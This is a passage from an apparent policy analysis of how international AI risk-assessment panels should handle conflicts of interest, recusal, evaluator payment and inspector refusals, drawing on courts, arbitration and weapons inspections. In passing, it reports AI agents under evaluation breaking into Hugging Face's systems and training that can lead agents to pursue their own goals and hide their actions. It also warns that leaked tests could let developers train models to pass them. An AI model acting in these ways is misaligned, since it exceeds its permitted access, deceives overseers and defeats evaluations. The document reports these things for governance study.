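The EU's AI panel goes beyond disclosure. A recital in the European Commission's (2025) rules for the panel calls for experts who are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The UN members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta could not serve under that standard. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) reports that the Commission announced sixty experts in June 2026, so it evidently found enough people without such ties. However, the EU panel's job is more delicate than the UN panel's because its experts help a regulator supervise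 particular companies.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks that Bengio has chaired. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on the work, but the chair and a team of writers decide what to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the chair's own advisers separately, along with a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute.

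The advisory panel resembles the non-voting assessors that Bernard Loder was prepared to accept in 1920. A government's nominee can point out an error or explain how a risk looks from her country, but cannot block a sentence in the report. This arrangement suits a scientific report better than it suited a court. States fought for a vote at the Court because its judgments would bind them, whereas they can ignore a report.

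The drawback is that much depends on the chair. Kahl notes that Bengio had authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. Because the chair picked the writers, they are a limited check on his views. On the UN panel, Bengio is one of forty members and did not choose the others.

Kahl also describes British government funding for two organizations Bengio founded. In April 2025 the government announced that it would give one of them, the research institute Mila, a £720,000 contract without competition to employ staff who answered to the chair. The government confirmed that officials had assessed conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but has not published the assessment. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to the other organization, LawZero, for a project he leads. In reply to questions in Parliament,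 ministers said that the board has no role in choosing grants, but they did not answer the question about declarations and recusals.

Kahl, who does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing, argues that each institution checks its own contract, grant or appointment, and none has to consider how one person's roles affect each other. Double-hatting in arbitration creates a similar problem, because the tribunal in one case may know little about an arbitrator's work in another.

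The overlap also makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than it appears. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of the evidence, so if both bodies reach the same conclusion about a risk, they are partly repeating one assessment.

### What the panel can decide

Neither body can issue binding orders. The UN panel synthesizes existing research, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It cannot set rules, enforce standards or license a model. At the UN press briefing on 1 July, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicize its work. States are supposed to discuss what to do at a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

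The panel's limited power is the best argument for light rules on conflicts of interest. No company pays damages and no state loses territory because of a panel report. Other scientists can also check the panel's sources and disagree in public, whereas nobody outside a court can examine its deliberations.

But the panel can still harm a company's reputation, and it has started to assess events at particular companies. On 21 September 2026 it released a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own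 and hide what they do.

The panel's finding that someone neglected basic security in an incident at a named company, OpenAI, comes close to a judgment of fault, even though the panel did not rule that OpenAI had broken any law or owed anyone compensation. A party to an arbitration could have challenged a member of the tribunal beforehand, but the resolution gives a company no right to challenge a panel member, or even to reply.

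Barral and Nickel work for two of OpenAI's competitors, and Tadesse works for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Their interests don't all favor the same conclusions. A competitor's employee might welcome criticism of OpenAI's security but resist a conclusion about training methods that her own company also uses. The press release does not mention whether any of the three stood aside. The panel had thirty-seven other members who could have written the brief.

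## Which devices would work in an AI risk assessment body

The UN panel reviews research and has no power over any company. A stronger international body could assess particular AI systems, or how safely their developers work, and publish findings for governments to act on. No such body exists, so how well devices like party-appointed members and challenges would work in one can only be inferred from the legal cases, weapons inspections and 2026 proposals for auditing AI companies. Each device also depends on conditions that an AI body may not meet, such as two equal sides or a good supply of unconnected experts.

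### How a risk assessment differs from a lawsuit

A lawsuit between states has two sides, and a court can give each the same number of judges. A dangerous AI model affects its developer, the developer's home state, rival developers and every country whose people might use the model or be harmed by it. These parties don't form two equal camps. A country with no AI industry may want strict findings about every developer, while one with a leading developer may want a mild finding about that company and a harsh one about its foreign rival.

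Courts mostly establish what has already happened, whereas risk assessors make forecasts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these forecasts are hard to check because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but AI risk assessors can't wait for a catastrophe they are trying to help prevent. They can't rely on settled criteria either, because the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A member who wants to protect a company could therefore present loyalty as scientific caution, and colleagues would struggle to prove otherwise.

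A judgment on a border can last for decades, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of an AI system may mislead within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that the leading labs average about two months between releases, and they want assessors to review each new version afresh. The same assessors would therefore deal with the same companies again and again, much like arbitrators with repeat appointments.

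The evidence also comes mostly from one side, whereas in a lawsuit each party files documents and challenges the other's. An AI developer holds nearly all the information about how it trained and tested its model, and much of it is secret for good commercial or security reasons. Developers also currently decide which assessors get access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their conclusions to keep access to the next model.

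Finally, few people with the necessary skills have no ties to the industry. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. That number has probably grown, but Kalkar and colleagues still describe a small pool of experts that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. A state that needs a judge ad hoc can usually find a retired judge who has never worked for the other side, but an AI body would have much more trouble finding an expert on a subject such as deceptive behaviour in AI models who has never worked for a developer.

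### Partisans who want the same answer

At the International Court of Justice, two partisans appointed by opposing states cancel each other's votes, but two partisans in an AI body may want the same result. For example, if the body must decide whether the most advanced AI systems pose a low or a high risk of catastrophe, two members from states whose biggest companies would suffer from a finding of high risk might both vote "low risk" whatever the evidence.

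Nine neutral members sit with them, and each is equally likely to vote either way. Without the two partisans, the chance of a "low risk" finding is 50%. With them, the body has eleven members and needs six votes, so four of the nine neutral members are enough:

1/2 + 126/512 ≈ 0.746

Nine members can vote in 512 ways. In half of these, at least five choose "low risk". In another 126, exactly four do, and the partisans' two votes bring the total to six. The chance of a "low risk" result therefore rises from 50% to about 75%.

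Neutral experts should do better than coin flips. The last column of the table shows the results if the risk is high and each neutral member has a 70% chance of recognizing this.

| Partisans for "low risk" alongside nine neutral members | Chance of "low risk" if neutral votes are coin flips | Chance of a mistaken "low risk" if neutral members are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
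| Two | 75% | 27% |
| Four | 91% | 54% |

Adding neutral members dilutes the effect only slowly. In the coin-flip model, two partisans among 21 neutral members still raise the chance of "low risk" to about 67%. The model exaggerates the effect because it treats the neutral votes as independent. Real assessors would read the same test results and often agree, and two partisans can't change the outcome of a lopsided vote.

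A consensus rule lets one partisan member block any finding, however many members are neutral. If developers may release a model unless the body calls it dangerous, a blocked finding has the same effect as a finding of "low risk". An AI body should therefore decide by majority and publish its dissents.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offers some evidence of this danger. Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues said that its consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. They also said the panel had understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of its models' projections. Scientists' caution could explain part of that record. But according to the paper, an AI body could expect similar pressure, from developers as well as governments.

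The AI powers would sometimes disagree. In an assessment of an American model, a Chinese partisan might vote "high risk" and cancel the American's vote. But the two might vote together on whether all developers should face stricter limits. The neutral members would therefore have the least protection from partisan votes on questions that affect the whole industry.

Partisan members from opposing sides would suit a narrower arrangement in which two AI powers agreed to check each other. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent from 1987, when Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors. The two sides had equal stakes, and each had a strong motive to catch the other cheating. A similar agreement on AI could borrow much more from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal than a body open to every state could.

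### A vote for the state under assessment

If the assessed state has a voting seat, an opponent needs an equal vote to balance it, and most AI assessments would not have such an opponent. Supporters of the seat would have to rely on three other arguments.

An AI risk assessment body would depend on countries' consent, because no one can force the United States or China to join. The United States voted against even the UN's AI panel, which only reviews research. A slightly biased body that includes the countries building the most advanced AI might achieve more than a fair one without them.

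Access is probably the strongest argument, because developers work under national laws that can keep foreigners out. Brundage and colleagues point to Chinese rules on storing data locally and sending it abroad, and to American export controls that may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Only those governments can make exceptions, and they might do so more readily for a body they help to run.

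The third argument is that a body that kept out everyone from the countries with leading developers would lose many of the people best able to do the work. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which assessment organizations set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards, were based in the United States or Britain.

These are good reasons to involve the AI powers, but they don't justify a vote on the findings. A vote may persuade a state to join without ensuring that it cooperates later. Croatia abandoned its arbitration with Slovenia even though it had appointed one of the arbitrators. A voting member would also learn how the assessors test a model and could tell the developer, much as Slovenia's arbitrator passed on what his colleagues were thinking. The developer could then train its model to pass. The body can use American or Chinese experts without letting them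 vote on their own countries' companies.

Weapons inspectors work under a stricter rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a state that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection. The head of the inspecting organization chooses the team, which may not include a national of either state. The drafters could have balanced the team between the two states, as the International Court of Justice balances its bench, but they excluded nationals of both.

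The AI powers could instead sit on a governing council that sets the budget and decides which kinds of system to assess, while a separate panel writes the findings. None of the 2026 proposals tests this arrangement internationally. A council that dislikes a finding could cut the budget, though fixing the budget for several years at a time would help. If the AI powers still insisted on voting on findings, the body should at least decide by majority, record each vote and bar members from voting on their own country's developers.

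### A national expert without a vote

A non-voting expert from the assessed state could explain its laws, translate documents and correct mistakes about how a company works. This would be useful because Brundage and colleagues expect language and cultural differences to make it harder for foreigners to understand a developer's safety practices.

If judges ad hoc at the International Court of Justice had no vote, a party with a national among the permanent judges could have an advantage over a party without one. An AI body can avoid this imbalance by barring members from voting on assessments of their own country's developers. It must also let the non-voting expert comment before the members decide and keep the expert out of their private discussions, both of which are easy to do.

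Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, representatives of the inspected state may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. They attend staff interviews and may object that a question is irrelevant. If the chief inspector disagrees, the inspectors give the state the question in writing and may note in their report any refusal to answer. An AI body could copy these rules almost unchanged, but its assessors would have to keep their test questions secret from both the expert and the company.

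### A neutral majority and a neutral chair

A neutral majority matters even more in an AI body than in a court, because partisan members with aligned interests can combine their votes. It works only if the body decides by majority vote, since under consensus a single member can block what the majority wants. Neutral members must also be free of commercial as well as national ties. A Brazilian scientist who works for an American developer has no national tie to the United States but has a strong reason to care about findings on her employer and its competitors.

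A few hundred specialists could fill a bench of nine or eleven, but probably couldn't also staff large teams for several assessments at once. The body could save the specialists for the testing and fill some of the voting seats from other fields, such as nuclear safety, aviation and statistics. People from these fields know how to judge evidence about rare disasters and seldom have money in AI. They would make some technical mistakes, and Jackson and colleagues stress that useful estimates require knowledge of AI as well as of the particular danger. Non-voting specialists, including some with industry ties, could supply much of the AI knowledge they lack.

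A neutral chair is useful but would attract pressure. Developers who return every few months would have an incentive to court the chair, just as the national members do at the claims tribunal in The Hague. Rotating the chair between assessments would spread the pressure, and an odd number of members would remove the need to give the chair a casting vote.

A small neutral bench has a political drawback. Jackson and colleagues expect that broad participation adds legitimacy but makes agreement harder, and that a smaller specialized body may work better but struggle to win trust or obtain information. The governing council and the national experts would have to supply some of that trust.

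### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In arbitration, letting one side choose an arbitrator is tolerable because the other side also chooses one and a neutral member presides. When a developer hires the firm that tests its model, nobody chooses for the public and no neutral member presides.

Developers still mostly choose their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their labs with access like an employee's. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues count evaluators as independent, even if they work inside the lab, as long as the company neither pays them nor has authority over them. An evaluator whom the company selects and pays does not meet that standard.

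Kalkar and colleagues compare this market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that was refused the top grade could try another agency. They propose to separate payment from choice in four steps:

1. The law requires developers to pay fees into a common fund.
2. An administrator, whom neither the developers nor the evaluators control, runs the fund.
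3. The administrator's committee assigns a qualified evaluator to each job, through rotation or a competition that does not turn on price alone.
4. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the result, and never sees the findings.

The developer may object to an assigned evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Evaluators earn no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults, because either would give them a reason to skew their findings. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers also study random assignment, which would make it harder for either side to cultivate a particular evaluator.

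Brundage and colleagues agree that letting companies choose has caused trouble in other industries, but they don't endorse a replacement because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They suggest exploring payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. That might work for accidents whose cost is known, but an insurer has less reason to care about a catastrophe so large that it couldn't pay the claims.

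The writers have an interest too, because more audits would mean more work for their field. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, and Kalkar and her co-authors belong to organizations that promote or carry out AI evaluation. But both papers recommend limits on evaluators' freedom to profit, which makes their advice more credible.

New American laws only partly follow it. An Illinois law requires large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them, but it does not specify who approves the auditors. California will designate verification organizations but does not require developers to use them.

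These domestic proposals do not address a further problem for an international body, which cannot tax companies. States would have to collect the fees and pass them on, so the state with the largest developers would control the largest payments. If that state paid annually, it could easily punish an unwelcome finding by withholding the next payment, so the treaty should require it to pay several years in advance.

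### Which ties to list and publish

A list of conflicts works if the body can describe the ties in advance, members can find out whether they have them, and enough people remain after those with serious ties step aside. Financial ties meet the first two conditions well, but the third is harder to meet.

Kalkar and colleagues support recusal for anyone who owns shares directly in the assessed company or has an immediate relative who does. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders only from serving as lead auditors and let them take other roles if they disclose their shares. They fear that a complete ban would exclude too many experts, since many hold shares in private companies and cannot sell them quickly. They also distinguish direct holdings from those held through a diversified investment fund.

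An international body could combine the two rules. Voting members would own no shares in any leading developer, since good news for one company can be bad news for another. This strict rule is practical because the voting bench is small. Specialists who own shares could still answer narrow technical questions if the body published their holdings.

The body needs a separate rule on evaluators' income. In other industries, regulators have treated a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that either figure suits AI, because there are so few leading developers. An audit firm that earned equal fees from each of them, and had no other clients, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its fees and eleven to keep each below 10%. Paying evaluators from a common fund removes much of this difficulty,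 because no single developer is the firm's client. The body should still bar evaluators from selling a company advice on how to fix the faults they find, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

Political and ideological conflicts are much harder to list. A government post or grant can be declared on a form, but a belief that AI will destroy humanity, or that such fears are absurd, cannot be treated like a shareholding. Kalkar and colleagues admit they have no solution and call for more research. They also repeat a warning that evaluators and company staff move in the same social circles and think alike about risk, which could produce a "monoculture".

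The dispute over Judge Elaraby's interview suggests a workable rule for recusal, though applying it to AI is an inference, not a recommendation of the 2026 proposals. General views about AI should not disqualify anyone, or the body would have to rely on people who had never thought about the subject. A member should step aside after publicly committing to an answer on the question under assessment. A researcher who has argued for slower AI development could assess a new model, but would have to step aside after telling a newspaper that the model was safe or that its developer was lying about it. The body could also appoint people with a range of views and publish how each conclusion follows from the evidence, so that critics can check it.

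An AI risk assessment body should publish its evaluators' disclosure forms. International tribunals can rely partly on the opposing party to search for hidden ties, as Spain eventually did with the arbitrator Stanimir Alexandrov. A developer under assessment would search for ties that might hurt it, but would have no reason to expose an evaluator who favoured it. Journalists and rival scientists could expose such an evaluator, but only if they can see the forms.

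### Challenges by colleagues or an outsider

Members can fairly judge a challenge to a colleague if they don't depend on that colleague and aren't open to the same complaint. In a field of a few hundred people, neither condition is likely to hold. Many members will have worked together, and a ruling that a past consulting job disqualifies one of them might disqualify several others. An outside authority should therefore decide challenges, as at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal.

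The outsider needs expertise in conflicts of interest more than expertise in AI, so a retired international judge might be suitable. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for disputes over access to information, in which an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. They would send technical disputes over a finding to evaluators who took no part in the original work. An AI risk assessment body should likewise handle complaints about a person's ties separately from complaints about the science.

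Speed matters more in an AI risk assessment than in court. ICSID cases normally stop while a challenge to an arbitrator is decided. If an assessment did the same, a six-week delay could use up most of the time in which its findings were useful, when the developer releases a new model every two months. The work should continue during the challenge, with a reserve member ready to take over.

The right to challenge also has to extend beyond the assessed developer. In an arbitration, each side tries to remove people who favour the other, so the two sets of challenges roughly balance. If only the developer could challenge members of an AI body, it would remove its critics and leave its friends, even if each successful challenge was justified. Other affected states should have the same right, or the body could appoint an official to bring challenges on the public's behalf. Giving every state this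 right invites delay, so objections to a member's general suitability should come at appointment, and later objections should concern a new fact or a tie to the particular developer.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and the body that assesses it. It works when enough other experts can do the job in the meantime, which is only partly true when the people waiting come from a developer. After two years away, an engineer's loyalty to her old team is no longer fresh, but she may also know little about its current methods.

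Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases where a long wait would be too restrictive. A recent employee could handle a specific technical task but not lead the audit, and the auditors would have to explain the exception publicly. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could act as a front while the former employee did the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would make it riskier to act as a front.

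A waiting period before departing members can join a developer deprives the body of less expertise, because they have already done their work. It also addresses a stronger temptation, since an assessor who hopes to join a developer next year at several times her present salary has a reason to please it now. The main drawback is that good candidates may refuse to serve, so the body might have to pay departing members during the wait.

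### Bans on private contact

A tribunal can ban private contact with the parties because they can present everything in writing or at a hearing. But AI assessors need to interview engineers, ask how a system records its actions and get help when a test breaks. A complete ban would leave them with only the documents the company chose to send.

The body can instead separate the investigation from the decision. Evaluators would talk to company staff and keep a record that all voting members could read. The voting members would have no contact with the company outside formal meetings, and nobody could discuss the likely finding with the company. Kalkar and colleagues would also have evaluators file a plan before testing begins and explain any later change, which would make it easier to notice if a conversation with the company had led someone to drop an awkward test.

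A leak from an AI risk assessment body could do different damage from Jernej Sekolec's leak to Slovenia, which gave one party an advantage over the other. An AI evaluator who revealed the tests could help a developer make a dangerous system look safe, and no opposing party would have an immediate reason to complain. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. They also want the developer to have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors. If the developer sends its corrections in writing and the body publishes as many as secrecy allows, there is little need for private lobbying.

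### Refusing named inspectors

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may reject individual inspectors without explaining why. Its *General Rules of Verification* set out the procedure:

1. The organization proposes inspectors and tells each state their names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications.
2. A state has 30 days to refuse any of them. If it stays silent, it has accepted them.
3. It may withdraw its acceptance later, with effect after another 30 days.
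4. Once it receives notice of an inspection, it may not remove anyone from that team.
5. It must accept enough inspectors for the teams to rotate. If refusals hamper the work, the organization's head must refer the matter to its Executive Council.

The right to refuse individual inspectors gives a suspicious government some control over who enters its most sensitive sites, and may persuade it to join. It works if the inspectors are interchangeable, so that the organization can replace anyone a state refuses. Two disputes show what happens when inspectors are not interchangeable.

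In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Grossi, the agency's director general, said Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts on uranium enrichment. He condemned the step but conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency "formally permitted" it. Iran's stated reason was retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, not bias on the part of any inspector (AFP, *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023).

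Syria achieved a similar result by refusing a visa. A team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was holding regular talks with Syria about gaps in the country's chemical weapons declaration. From April 2021, Syria would not admit the team's lead technical expert, whom the OPCW had sent there many times before. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports the OPCW's position that Syria had no right to decide who was on the team. Syria's foreign minister still made the expert's exclusion a condition of further talks, according to the United Nations.

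In early 2023 the OPCW sent a smaller team on two visits, but the team could not hold technical consultations and achieved little. *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) records that 20 of the 24 problems with Syria's declaration remained unsolved that September. The United Nations reported that the talks resumed on 30 October with all the required experts, after a gap of more than two and a half years. The OPCW eventually got the experts it required, but a leading AI developer would make about fifteen releases during a delay that long.

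An AI body would be even more vulnerable. If only a handful of people can test a model for a particular danger, a state or company could stop the test by refusing two or three of them. The body should therefore require anyone who objects to an evaluator to show the outside authority that the evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks qualifications. If the AI powers would not join on those terms, the body could allow each of them one or two unexplained refusals when it first draws up its list of evaluators, before anyone knows which assessments will follow. This compromise is inferred from the Convention's ban on changing a team after notice of an inspection, and no one has tried it with AI.

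A government with no right to refuse an evaluator can still deny them a visa, so the body needs a way to discourage obstruction. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had insufficient evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A finding of insufficient evidence is safer when a government blocks an evaluator against the company's wishes. But if governments let companies release models with that finding, a company with something to hide would prefer it to a full test.
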